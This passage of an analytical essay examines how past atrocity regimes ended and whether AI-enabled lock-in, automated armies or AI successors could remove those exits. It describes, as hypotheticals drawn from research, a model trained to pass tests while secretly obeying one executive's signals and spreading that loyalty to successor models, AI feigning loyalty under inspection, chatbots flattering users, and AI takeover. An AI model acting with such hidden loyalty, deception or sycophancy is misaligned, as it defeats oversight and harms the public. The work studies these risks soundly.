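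Part of the increase reflects a fall in the number of coups. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz link that fall to changes in Western foreign policy after the Cold War and to the decline of military governments. Military governments made up 38 per cent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10 per cent when they wrote the paper.

Svolik's count includes few rulers as murderous as the six. It omits Hitler, who died before the period it covers, and Stalin and Mao, who died of natural causes in office. Pol Pot and Amin are presumably among the 16 leaders whom foreign forces removed. The other 14 or so, and nearly all the leaders who fell to coups and uprisings, ran governments that killed far fewer people.

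### Whether the regime falls with its ruler

Removing a dictator ends his regime less than half of the time. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. Amin's overthrow of Obote in Uganda in 1971 counts as a change of regime because a different group took control. When Hosni Mubarak became president of Egypt after Anwar Sadat's assassination in 1981, the regime continued because the same group stayed in charge.

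By this definition, about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. Coups often lead to further coups. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, which uses data from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders installed by coups lost power sooner than those who extended their own rule by manipulating the system.

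Geddes and her co-authors class Amin's government as *personalist*, meaning one man controlled policy and appointments. Amin was a general, but he shut most of the army out of decisions. More than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that ended did so through force, compared with more than 60 per cent of dominant-party regimes. "Force" here covers coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions, so these figures don't show how often revolt alone was enough to end a regime.

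Personalist rulers also have more to fear from losing office. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death afterwards, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. They suggest that outsiders who want such a ruler to leave may have to offer him a safe place to live.

Personalist regimes usually fall with their rulers, whereas party regimes often outlast several leaders, as the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties outlasted Stalin and Mao. Fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. Regimes that negotiated their departure may have governed countries where democracy was already more likely, so force may not explain the difference.

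### Assassination attempts that killed or missed

Assassination attempts tend to happen when a country is already in trouble. In an average year, a national leader has a 2.4 per cent chance of facing an attempt, and war more than doubles that chance. Changes that follow an assassination may therefore have the same causes as the attempt.

In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. They searched the archives of three American newspapers and found 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They excluded plots that the authorities uncovered in advance and killings by people trying to seize power for themselves. Their main comparison uses the 251 attempts in which the assassin fired a gun, set off a bomb or used another weapon.

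At that point, they argue, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Amin survived in 1976 because a grenade bounced off his chest before it exploded and killed bystanders, and Hitler survived in 1939 because he left the Munich beer hall early.

The basic equation is *y* = *βS* + *γX* + *ε*. Here *y* is the outcome, such as a move to democracy between the year before the attempt and the year after. *S* is 1 if the leader died and 0 if he survived. *X* is other factors, including the weapon, because guns killed the leader about 30 per cent of the time and explosives only 7 per cent. *ε* is everything else that affects the outcome. If luck decides *S*, *β* measures the effect of the leader's death.

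Jones and Olken tested this assumption by comparing the countries before the attempts. Countries where attempts succeeded and countries where they failed looked similar in seven of eight respects, including war, democracy and the leader's time in office. Only population differed significantly, and one significant difference in eight comparisons is unsurprising.

"Hit or Miss?", a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move from autocracy to democracy if an assassination attempt killed the autocrat than if he survived it. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Later changes of leader were also 19 points more likely to follow legal procedures. Killing a democratic leader had no such effects.

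The 13-point rise in the chance of democracy applies only to successful attempts on autocrats, and about three-quarters of attempts fail. Jones and Olken also compared years with attempts to similar years without them. A successful attempt again raised the chance of democracy by 13 points, while a failed one lowered it by about one point, which could be random variation. Overall, an attempt on an autocrat raised the chance by roughly three points and hardly changed how likely later leaders were to take power lawfully. This comparison is less reliable because attempts do not occur at random. Jones and Olken also found that natural and accidental deaths of autocrats made institutional change more likely, but the effect was much smaller and limited to extreme autocrats.

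The study is a poor guide to what would have followed the death of a leader like Hitler or Pol Pot. It counts a country as an autocracy if it scores zero or below on Polity, a scale from −10 to 10, so many of its autocrats were far milder than these two. Its main outcome is democracy, not the number of civilians killed. Polity scores also miss most changes from one dictatorship to another. Geddes and her co-authors point out that the scores barely changed when Amin replaced Obote. If a mass murderer's successor stopped the killing but ruled as a dictator, this measure would record no change.

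Among the 59 leaders killed is Juvénal Habyarimana, whose death set off the Rwandan genocide. His case shows how far a single outcome can depart from the average, though it does not refute that average. A leader's death made a major war about 25 percentage points less likely to continue, though the evidence is weak, and made a smaller conflict about 33 percentage points more likely to escalate.

### When uprisings lead to mass killing

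People who rise against a government risk provoking the mass killing they want to prevent or stop. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2018), in *Nonviolent Resistance and Prevention of Mass Killings During Popular Uprisings*, examined 308 campaigns between 1955 and 2013 that sought to overthrow a government, break away from a state, or expel a colonial power or occupying army. In 132 of them, or 43 per cent, government-led forces intentionally killed at least 1,000 civilians in one sustained episode, which was the study's definition of a mass killing.

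The risk of mass killing depended heavily on the opposition's methods. Governments carried out mass killings during 92 of the 135 violent campaigns (68 per cent), but only 40 of the 173 mainly nonviolent ones (23 per cent). Perkoski and Chenoweth think rulers are less desperate when they can give up power without fearing for their lives. Soldiers may also refuse to shoot unarmed people, and rulers who expect this may not give the order. Nonviolent campaigns are shorter too, which leaves less time for a massacre.

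In October 2000, several hundred thousand people gathered in Belgrade, Serbia, after President Slobodan Milošević refused to accept an election defeat. Police and soldiers disobeyed orders to fire, and many said they did so because the protesters posed little threat. The student movement Otpor had spent years trying to win over the police and soldiers. Perkoski and Chenoweth estimate that when nonviolent movements persuade members of the armed forces to defect, the odds of a mass killing fall by as much as 88 per cent. Defections can protect people only while a ruler needs human beings to do the killing, and AI might remove that need.

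Compared with campaigns in which neither side had foreign support, mass killing was nearly 25 times as likely when only the opposition had it, 21 times as likely when both sides did, and 5 times as likely when only the government did. These multiples come from logistic regressions, which normally measure odds, so the differences in probability would be smaller. Campaigns to remove the national leadership also faced over ten times the risk of mass killing that campaigns with territorial goals did.

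Syria shows why these patterns are hard to interpret. Protests there began in March 2011 and were mostly peaceful at first, but about 2,000 people had died by August. Another 3,100 died over the next five months. In the first half of 2012, when much of the opposition had taken up arms, about 8,200 died. Armed resistance may have led the government to kill more people, but protesters had also taken up arms in response to the killing. Similarly, foreign states may aid an opposition because it is already in a dangerous conflict.

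Perkoski and Chenoweth warn against inferring causes from their results. They controlled for political and economic conditions but could not rule out the possibility that nonviolent movements arise under milder governments. Their results on coups are also inconsistent. They link recent coup attempts to more mass killing in the text, but to less in their ranking of the best predictors.

A mass killing in the previous five years was one of the best predictors of another, which is more troubling for people already living under an atrocity regime. A government that has carried out one mass killing has already found troops who will kill civilians. The study also covers only whether mass killings follow uprisings, not whether uprisings end one already under way, so its finding that nonviolent campaigns are safer gives little reason to think that peaceful protest would have stopped the Khmer Rouge.

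### Why people under terror rarely revolt

A revolt requires many people to act at once, and each needs some idea of what the others will do. Suppose 100,000 people in a city would each join a protest if they expected at least 50,000 others. If each expects only a few hundred, they all stay home, even though they would all have come if they had known about the others.

Terror keeps people from learning one another's views, as the isolation of villages did during China's famine. Under Stalin, anyone who complained to a colleague risked being named in that colleague's confession. Milder autocracies give their opponents more opportunities to coordinate. *Autocratic Elections*, a study in the journal *World Politics*, argues that elections, even under a dictatorship, make it easier for an opposition to act together. Ceauşescu's rally had a similar effect because it let the 100,000 people gathered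 there hear how many others wanted him gone.

The absence of revolt is therefore not evidence that people support a regime. Germans did not revolt in 1945, although Hitler had lost most of his popularity by then. Prisoners in the Soviet camps were discontented under Stalin, but their major uprisings came after his death.

Statistics on uprisings include only revolts that people dared to begin, mostly in places where success seemed possible. Their success rate therefore does not apply to a country where nobody dares to protest.

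### How rulers prevent coups

An officer plotting a coup cannot find out whether his colleagues would join without risking that one of them will report him. Rulers make coups harder still by *coup-proofing*, as political scientists call it. They divide the armed forces into rival organisations with separate commanders, promote officers for loyalty and have each force watch the others. A general who seizes the capital may then have to fight another force that has its own reasons to defend the ruler.

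Geddes and her co-authors find that personalist rulers often keep their freedom of action by balancing competing groups of supporters, and that the army, or one faction of it, is only one of those groups. Hitler had the SS alongside the army, and Amin had his secret police and thousands of foreign recruits, though rivalries within Amin's forces also helped Tanzania defeat him. In a later book chapter, *Why Dictatorships Fall*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer.

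Svolik explains how a ruler can escape the threat of a coup altogether. Most dictators begin by sharing power with allies, who can threaten to remove them. But the allies would probably be killed if a coup failed, so they may not act when the ruler takes a little more power than they agreed to. After he has done this several times, they are too weak to stop him. Svolik thinks this happens rarely, because allies often act in time. He calls the rulers who succeed "established autocrats", and his examples include Stalin after the purges and Mao in his later years.

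Insiders seldom remove a ruler who has already killed or frightened off everyone able to challenge him. A foreign invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule, a stroke ended Stalin's, and an uprising aided by NATO bombing ended Muammar Gaddafi's. The six cases resemble these rulers much more than the 303 leaders in Svolik's table, two-thirds of whom fell to coups. The high overall rate of coups is therefore weak evidence that insiders would remove a ruler of this kind.

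## Arguments about foreign defeat and the ruler's death when no rival exists

Every ruler in Svolik's table governed one state among many. Suppose instead that one power has used AI to become militarily and economically stronger than everyone else combined. No outside force can defeat it, shelter its opponents or outcompete it. Its AI systems, including those that run its weapons and police, do what its ruler wants. This power might be a state that conquered or intimidated all the others, or a world government that a single faction captured.

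These assumptions rule out foreign defeat. They do not settle how much else would disappear along with foreign armies, or whether killing could still end when the ruler died, as Stalin's terror did.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue in detail that such a power could last. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They think AGI would make *lock-in* possible, meaning that a government or a set of values could become extremely hard to change for millions of years. They say little about how likely anyone is to use AGI this way.

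The argument starts with four reasons why governments have not lasted. Foreigners invaded or influenced them, and leaders aged and died. New technologies favoured new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. People inside the state also rebelled, often with help from soldiers or police. A world government would have no foreigners to fear. Medicine might stop ageing, and AI systems do not age. A dominant power would be so far ahead that a new invention would be unlikely to let a weaker group overtake it. It could also replace disloyal soldiers and officials with AI.

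To last, the regime would have to preserve its goals, carry them out and keep others from disrupting it. Preserving the goals is largely a storage problem. Suppose each stored copy of an instruction independently has a 1 per cent chance of picking up an error in a given year. If the regime keeps three copies and follows the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong that year is about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would spread them around the world.

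Carrying the goals out is harder. The AI systems would have to be *aligned*, meaning they try to do what the regime wants, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power would face an easier version of this problem than today's developers do. It could rely on AI of roughly human ability, test it for as long as it liked, and ban more capable systems it did not trust. They are still less certain of this than of the rest of their argument. If alignment fails, they expect AI systems with goals of their own to take over, so ordinary politics would probably not return.

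To prevent disruption, the regime would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or founding a settlement in space beyond its reach. Finnveden and colleagues think it could carry out whatever surveillance this took, because it could make many more loyal AI systems than there are people.

The economist Bryan Caplan had earlier considered, in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), whether a totalitarian government might one day rule the whole world and last. In a 2005 preview of the chapter for the economics website Econlib, he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was how briefly they lasted. He thought leadership succession had done most to change Soviet and Chinese ideology. He also argued that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Under a world government,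 there would be no freer countries for comparison. Caplan also worried that fear of pandemics, climate change or AI could lead governments to accept measures, such as widespread surveillance, that a totalitarian movement could later take over.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Stephen Clare's overview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "stable totalitarianism" to mean total control of a society for millennia or forever. Clare names three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: external competition, internal resistance and succession. He argues that AI could help a ruler overcome each of them, though he considers stable totalitarianism improbable.

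These arguments are more about how regimes fall than about how killing ends. In 32 of Conley and Hazlett's 43 cases, the killing stopped without the perpetrators' defeat, so a regime that nobody could overthrow might still stop killing, though perhaps because it had achieved its aims.

### What rivals did besides invade

Other states gave exiles somewhere to go. Hun Sen and Heng Samrin escaped to Vietnam, Obote's supporters fled to Tanzania, and the RPF built its army in Uganda. If one power governed everywhere, its opponents would have no other state to flee to. Even a victory like the RPF's, which the dataset classifies as domestic, would be much harder.

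Rivals also made reckless decisions dangerous. Hitler, Pol Pot and Amin all fell after attacking countries that could beat them. A ruler with no neighbours cannot bring down his own regime this way, and he can purge his army without worrying about the next war.

A ruler with no foreign rival could still ruin his own economy. Mao did so during the Great Leap Forward, and the party eventually changed course without a foreign invasion. But China could still buy grain abroad, and it became a net importer in 1961. A power that controlled all the world's farming and mismanaged all of it would have nowhere to buy food.

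The effect of foreign examples is harder to measure. Finnveden and colleagues note that Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably because its government feared well-equipped foreigners. Caplan's argument about richer neighbours fits the Soviet Union's last years better than 1953, when Stalin's lieutenants had more urgent reasons to end the terror. People can also make comparisons without looking abroad. Chinese peasants turned to household farming after the Great Leap because the communes had starved them. To prevent such comparisons, a regime without rivals would have to suppress its subjects' knowledge of their own past as well as remove foreign examples.

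Some foreign governments have also kept atrocity regimes going, as China and Thailand did for the Khmer Rouge. A ruler without rivals would have no such allies, but on these assumptions he would hardly need them.

### Removing outsiders from the 43 endings

Conley and Hazlett's dataset allows a rough count of how many past endings depended on outsiders. They attribute four of the 43 endings mainly to foreign armies, which leaves 39. The strategic shifts that outside pressure helped bring about also need to be subtracted from those 39.

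The World Peace Foundation labels a case "moderating influence of international actors" if outsiders pressed the perpetrators to give up mass killing. Tufts University applies this kind of label to the strategic shifts in Sudan (1985–2005), Burundi's civil war and Congo (1998–2003). Under a single dominant power, no outsiders could apply this pressure, so at least three of the sixteen strategic shifts would be lost as endings, and possibly all of them. The number is probably well above three, since Conley and Hazlett find that outsiders often encouraged and supported policy changes that reduced the killing.

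| Type of ending | All cases | Without foreign armies | Also without shifts influenced from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Strategic shift | 16 | 16 | 0 to 13 |
| Defeat | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 43 | 39 | 23 to 36 |

The table counts all four foreign interventions as defeats. One of them left the regime in place, and counting it as a strategic shift instead would make the lowest total 24. Darfur and Rwanda are also debatable. Tufts University codes Darfur as ending as planned but also notes international pressure there, and Rwanda's rebels had a foreign base. Removing both cases would lower the range to 21–34.

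After these deductions, roughly half of the endings remain, and perhaps more than three-quarters. But the remaining mix is worse for the victims, because killing that ended as planned makes up between 44 and 70 per cent of the cases in the last column, up from 37 per cent of all 43 cases.

Where an ending is removed from the table, the killing might still have stopped later for another reason. In Sudan, Burundi and Congo, Tufts University credits domestic moderates and military stalemate as well as foreign pressure, so those governments might have changed course without that pressure. But in all seven remaining defeats, the perpetrators faced an armed opponent they could not beat, and an AI-dominant power would be unlikely to face one.

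Many of the atrocities would not have happened in a world without rival states. Tufts University links the end of the killing in Congo partly to the withdrawal of foreign forces that had been fighting there. An analysis that removes foreigners from the end of such a war but keeps them at its start describes a case that could never have existed.

### Would a power without enemies kill less?

A ruler with no rivals would have one less reason to kill, because there would be no foreign war to help control the population. Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Part 6*, a commentary on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, argues that totalitarian regimes keep power by making people afraid of foreign enemies. In the novel, three superstates fight a war that none can win, which helps each of them control its own people.

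Fear of foreign enemies contributed to the killing in several of the six cases. Stalin's national operations killed people he suspected of loyalty to hostile neighbours, and Pol Pot's assault on the Eastern Zone followed a Vietnamese incursion. Conley found that most governments in her dataset faced a real threat, such as a rebel offensive, which also supports the objection. If nobody could threaten the ruler, much of this killing would have no purpose.

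But Caplan argues in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. A ruler with that ambition would still have it after his last rival was gone, and could pursue it at less risk. The Holocaust did not depend on a real threat either, since Europe's Jews posed none.

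Rulers also find enemies at home. In China, the deadliest phase of the Cultural Revolution began once the army and the new committees were in control and no group was strong enough to resist them.

AI could weaken another restraint, the ruler's need for workers. The Nazis kept some prisoners alive for a time because they needed their labor. A ruler whose AI systems did the work would have less need to force people to obey, but also less need to keep them alive. The absence of rivals would probably prevent many of the killings that governments commit to win wars, but it would offer much less protection against a ruler who wants to exterminate a group or remake a society.

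### What changed in 1953 and 1976

After Stalin and Mao died, they could no longer punish anyone, and the police or guards took orders from someone new. Those two conditions let Stalin's lieutenants end the terror and let Hua arrest the radicals. If either condition had been missing, these changes might not have happened.

A ruler who wanted to prevent a repetition could try to avoid dying, leave an AI system in charge or choose a human heir.

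### A ruler who does not age

Rulers have long tried to extend their lives. Clare mentions Chinese emperors who took elixirs that probably contained poisons such as lead, and North Korea's founder, Kim Il-Sung, who received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's long-serving president, spent millions of dollars of state money on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. AI might speed up medical research enough for such efforts to succeed.

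Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. The effect is surprisingly small, but the estimate reflects a world in which most dictators face other dangers.

Suppose a ruler who does not age has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing power to a coup, a revolt or an invasion. He would last ten years on average, and most people who take power in middle age can expect to live that long anyway. If AI reduced the yearly risk to 1 per cent, he would last a hundred years on average, and ageing would become the main limit on a ruler who did age. Stalin and Mao were already much closer to the second case, since each had eliminated or intimidated almost everyone who could have removed him. We can therefore infer little about an AI-dominant ruler from Sandberg's figure of four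 years.

Life extension would have blocked both successions for as long as it worked. With Stalin alive, Beria could not have dropped the Doctors' Plot case or released prisoners from the camps. An accident or an assassin could still kill a ruler who did not age, so he would also need protection.

A longer life also keeps a ruler in power more reliably than it keeps his policies the same. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals change with age, physical condition, social pressure and new information. Stalin and Mao each called off campaigns, and a ruler who lived for centuries would have many more opportunities to do so, and just as many to start new ones.

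The ruler's lieutenants might also act differently. Stalin's lieutenants could hope to outlive him. If that hope disappeared, some lieutenants might take greater risks to remove their ruler, though they would face an army that obeyed only him.

### An AI system that continues the policy

Clare describes a ruler who gives an AI system full control of the state's military, surveillance and cyber forces, with orders to keep pursuing his goals after he dies. A successor could not then take command of those forces. Beria could open the camps because his ministry obeyed him, and Hua could arrest the Gang of Four because armed guards followed his orders. If those guards had been machines that still followed Mao's instructions, the Politburo's approval would have made no difference. An AI system also might not share the fear that gave Stalin's lieutenants a reason to stop the terror.

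The ruler's instructions would still need interpreting. If he had ordered the system to punish enemies of the revolution, few people would remember the revolution fifty years later, and the system would have to decide who its enemies were. Error correction could preserve the order's wording but not settle its meaning. Human successors have used the freedom to reinterpret a ruler's legacy, as China's leaders did in their 1981 official assessment of Mao.

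Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a mind as well as a text. The mind could be an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the ruler wanted, or a digital copy of his brain, if that ever becomes possible. When a difficult question arose, the regime would start fresh copies of the stored mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, and compare their answers. The goals of new copies would have had little time to drift. Copies that knew less and had changed less would supervise the AI systems that had to learn about the current world.

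Copies of a ruler's brain could quarrel, because people want things for themselves. Each copy would pursue its own happiness, and copies of a man like Stalin might all want to be in charge. Finnveden and colleagues expect purpose-built AI to arrive earlier than such copies and to give a regime more control over the AI's goals.

Even careful copies might disagree about whether new information had corrupted a system or taught it something. A regime that feared change could then refuse to investigate the question further and choose a safe option, even if it was not the best. At the extreme, it could ban philosophical inquiry and stop technological progress so that unfamiliar questions rarely arose. A regime without rivals could stay that way for a very long time, because it would not risk falling behind another state and losing a war.

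This answer works better for some goals than for others. A regime could preserve a ban on opposition parties with few changes, but a programme to transform society would keep producing new circumstances. Preserving the ruler's goals also need not mean killing forever, because killing aimed at eliminating a particular group would stop when nobody in the group was left.

The ruler's distrust may be a more practical obstacle. If he hands over control while he is alive, he might be unable to reverse a mistake. If he arranges for the handover to happen at his death, someone may tamper with the arrangements before then. Stalin had two heads of his secret police executed, and a man like him would not easily give an AI system control of every weapon.

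The ruler could, however, inspect an AI system far more thoroughly than he could inspect any official. Testers could put thousands of copies through simulated crises, including the ruler's death. They could also examine the system's internal computations for signs that it was only pretending to be loyal. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a regime willing to pay for such inspection could develop AI that was transparent enough. If that proved impossible, a suspicious ruler would have good reason never to hand over control, and his death would still create a chance for the regime to end.

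An AI successor that worked as intended would do more than extending the ruler's life to prevent the kind of change that followed Stalin's death in 1953 and Mao's in 1976, because it would not depend on keeping one person alive. It would also require much more capable technology and much more trust from the ruler. A ruler who mainly wanted power for himself might not bother, since he would gain little from control after his death.

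### A chosen heir

Choosing a human heir is the oldest solution and the least reliable of the three. Mao's designated successor, Lin Biao, died while fleeing the country. Mao later chose Hua, who arrested his widow within a month of Mao's death. But heirs can preserve a regime. The Kim family had ruled North Korea for 76 years when Clare wrote, and power had passed from father to son twice.

AI would make it much easier for an heir to act alone. Malenkov, Khrushchev and Hua all needed the support of colleagues and armed men. An heir with sole command of an obedient AI army would need neither. He could end the killing on his first day in power without fearing a coup, or continue it even if every other senior official wanted it to stop. The change that followed Stalin's death in 1953 survived Beria's arrest because it served the interests of most of Stalin's lieutenants, but a change under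 a single heir would depend on what he wanted.

With a long series of heirs, there would still be several chances for the killing to end. If each heir had an independent one-in-five chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one of the first five would do so would be about two in three. But the ruler would try to choose someone who agreed with him, and each heir would do the same. Clare lists advanced lie detection among the technologies that could help a dictator identify dissidents. If it worked, a ruler could also use it on possible heirs to reduce the chance of choosing one who was hiding his real views.

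An unexpected death could upset all of these plans. Finnveden and colleagues note that a regime could start with imperfect stability, enough to last a few decades, and improve its methods over time. If the ruler died early in that process, he might leave AI systems built to obey a living person, with no clear rule about whom to obey next. His lieutenants would then have to settle the succession among themselves, as Stalin's did.

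## Arguments about coups, revolt and changes of policy when no rival exists

A ruler with no foreign enemies would still have guards, officials and subjects. By Svolik's count, coups removed about two-thirds of the dictators who fell by force. Whether coups and revolts could still happen depends on how much the ruler needs other people, and on whether his AI systems would do what he wants.

### Why rulers have needed other people

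The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She added that only robot soldiers could change this, because they might let one man destroy anyone he pleased (passage reproduced in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics*, 2013). *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969), an earlier version of the essay, quoted a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still consist mainly of people, so such forecasts deserve caution.

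*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a government that depends on human soldiers and police cannot do too much harm to the people they come from, because these forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders, as the Romanian army did in 1989.

Automation would remove a regime's need for people willing to kill, but that need did little to restrain the six atrocity regimes. Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot always found enough people to do the killing, and officials who refused usually only delayed it, as in Butare, Rwanda.

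### Replacing soldiers and officials

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human helpers to seize power. Until now, anyone attempting this has needed soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the state running afterwards, and any of them might refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a very small group, perhaps even one person, could take over a country.

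A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey him personally, whatever the law requires. A few people at an AI company might keep its most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or break into other people's computers. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about AI systems secretly loyal to one person.

Suppose the head of an AI company has a model trained to behave normally in every test but to follow his private orders when he signals. The government and the army adopt it because it is the best available. By then AI systems may do most of the work of building their successors, so the model could train the same loyalty into the next one. The machines guarding the government would already obey the executive when he decided to act.

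*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers use their unrestricted access to their company's next system to gather power. It adds that power could shift without anyone planning it if governments came to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise think automated armies could make coups more likely.

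These arguments mainly concern how someone gains power. A ruler who already has it would need to fear anyone who could change whose orders the machines follow, rather than his generals.

### The people behind the machines

Someone has to train the AI systems, write their instructions, control access to them and keep the data centres running. At least at first, humans would do this work, and there would be far fewer of them than there are officers in an army.

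A small group of plotters can keep a secret more easily than a large one, but a ruler can also watch each member much more closely. Suppose a traditional coup needs fifty officers, and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the plot. The chance that none of them does is about 36 per cent. If three engineers could take control of an automated army, that chance would rise to 94 per cent. But if the ruler had a 50 per cent chance of catching each engineer, the plot would have only about a 12 per cent chance of staying secret.

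A successful plot could also take control of more forces at once. Writing about war between states, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a cyber-attack can disable the enemy's weapons or give the attacker control of them. An insider could do the same. The soldiers who rose at Tororo in 1979 held one barracks for a day, but an engineer who captured an automated army's command system might control the whole army.

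A careful ruler could divide his forces among several AI systems built by separate teams. Dictators have long divided human armies this way, and the divisions in Amin's army helped the Tanzanians defeat him. A ruler with no neighbours would not risk being defeated by an invader. He could also require several people to approve every change to the systems, but those people could then act together against him, as a ruling committee can.

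His other option is to let AI systems maintain and guard themselves. That would leave no engineers to plot against him, but he would depend entirely on the systems having been built correctly. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. Systems with aims of their own could then remove him and take power, but his victims would be safe only if those aims included their safety.

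A coup by insiders would not necessarily save the victims either. Stalin's lieutenants ended the terror partly because it threatened them, and engineers whom a ruler could shoot at any time would have the same motive. But Stalin's successors also had to share power. If one person took over an automated army and didn't have to share power, the killing would end only if that person wanted it to.

### Strikes, taxes and mass refusal

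Kulveit and colleagues argue that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they needed people's labour, taxes and military service. A state that wants skilled workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes, have less reason to listen to their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its government would be in a similar position.

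Even an oil state needs oil workers, though. In the autumn of 1978, strikes in Iran's oilfields cut off much of the Shah's income, and he left the country the following January. If machines had pumped the oil, a strike would have cost the workers their wages while doing very little harm to the Shah. A general strike in a fully automated country would hurt mainly the strikers, especially if they depended on the government for food.

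Mass protest would also be much less effective. Successful uprisings have usually needed soldiers to change sides, and machines built to obey one person would not. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any pressure on the government.

Mass refusal had limits even before armies could be automated. Bernstein, in *Violence*, quotes Arendt's view that Gandhi's campaign against British rule in India would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin or Hitler. She considered Denmark an exception because nonviolent resistance there obstructed the deportation of the country's Jews. However, most of them escaped by boat to neutral Sweden, and a world under one power would have no neutral country to escape to.

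The German protests of 1941 and 1943 worked because Hitler wanted public support for a war. A ruler with no war to fight and no need for workers would have much less reason to give way.

This leverage would probably disappear gradually. While chip factories, mines or power lines still needed human workers, a strike by a few thousand of them might do more damage than a general strike does today. The best time for a revolt would therefore be before automation was complete, but most people might not realise that the government no longer needed them until it was too late.

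### Would better advice prevent disasters?

Many dictators have weakened or destroyed their own regimes through bad decisions. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill (2025) expects advanced AI to make this less common, because rulers could forecast the results of their plans much more accurately.

Better information might have helped during the Great Leap Forward. An AI system could have estimated the crop from satellite images without relying on frightened officials. But Mao rejected an accurate warning in Peng Dehuai's 1959 letter.

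Egorov and Sonin, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a mathematical model to explain why dictators keep making such mistakes. Repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but gives him more to lose in future. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, which makes wrong decisions more likely. Repression and bad decisions therefore reinforce each other. Their examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, the Great Leap and Pol Pot's collective farms.

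AI might break this cycle by giving a ruler an adviser that was both competent and loyal, but he would need a way to check its loyalty. Without one, he might prefer a weaker system that he trusted, just as Egorov and Sonin's dictator chooses less competent officials whom he trusts.

Fear could also corrupt the information the system learns from. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies. If people are afraid to complain, a system trained on what they say in public will overestimate how content they are. People harmed by a biased system can protest in a democracy, which helps officials find the fault, but in a dictatorship they mostly keep quiet and the fault may go unnoticed.

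The engineers might be afraid as well. If the ruler punished them whenever their system contradicted him, they would train it to agree. Commercial chatbots already have this fault to some extent, because developers train them to please users. Nonrival (2026), a newsletter, summarises a Stanford study of real conversations in which chatbots confirmed and amplified users' distorted beliefs. CyberPeace (2026) describes a man with no history of mental illness who came to believe within weeks that he was living in an artificial reality. Such cases show that a system can flatter its users even when its developers have no ruler to fear. However, they involve consumer products and vulnerable users, and a government could pay for a better system.

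A ruler who wanted the truth could probably get it more easily from AI than from officials. He could privately ask many copies of a system the same question, and nobody would risk their life by answering. He would be most likely to reject the advice when it threatened a project he cared about, as Mao did.

AI advice would prevent a ruler's honest mistakes more reliably than it would prevent deliberate killing. During a famine the ruler had not intended, it could save millions of lives. If he was killing people on purpose, better advice would mainly help him stay in power.

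### Economic failure without a competitor

Economic failure has endangered dictators by leaving them unable to pay their soldiers, making their subjects envy richer countries, and weakening them against other states. A power with automated forces and no rivals would avoid nearly all of these dangers, because its machines would need electricity and spare parts but no wages.

Repression would still harm the economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) points out that censorship and surveillance can reduce an economy's ability to innovate, although the data a state collects can speed up AI research. Slow innovation is dangerous when a competitor is catching up, but a government that already controlled everything could stagnate for a very long time without losing power.

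Governments of poor countries with rivals have also survived economic disasters. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power through the famine of 1958 to 1962, and North Korea's government survived a famine in the 1990s, even as ordinary people in both countries starved to death.

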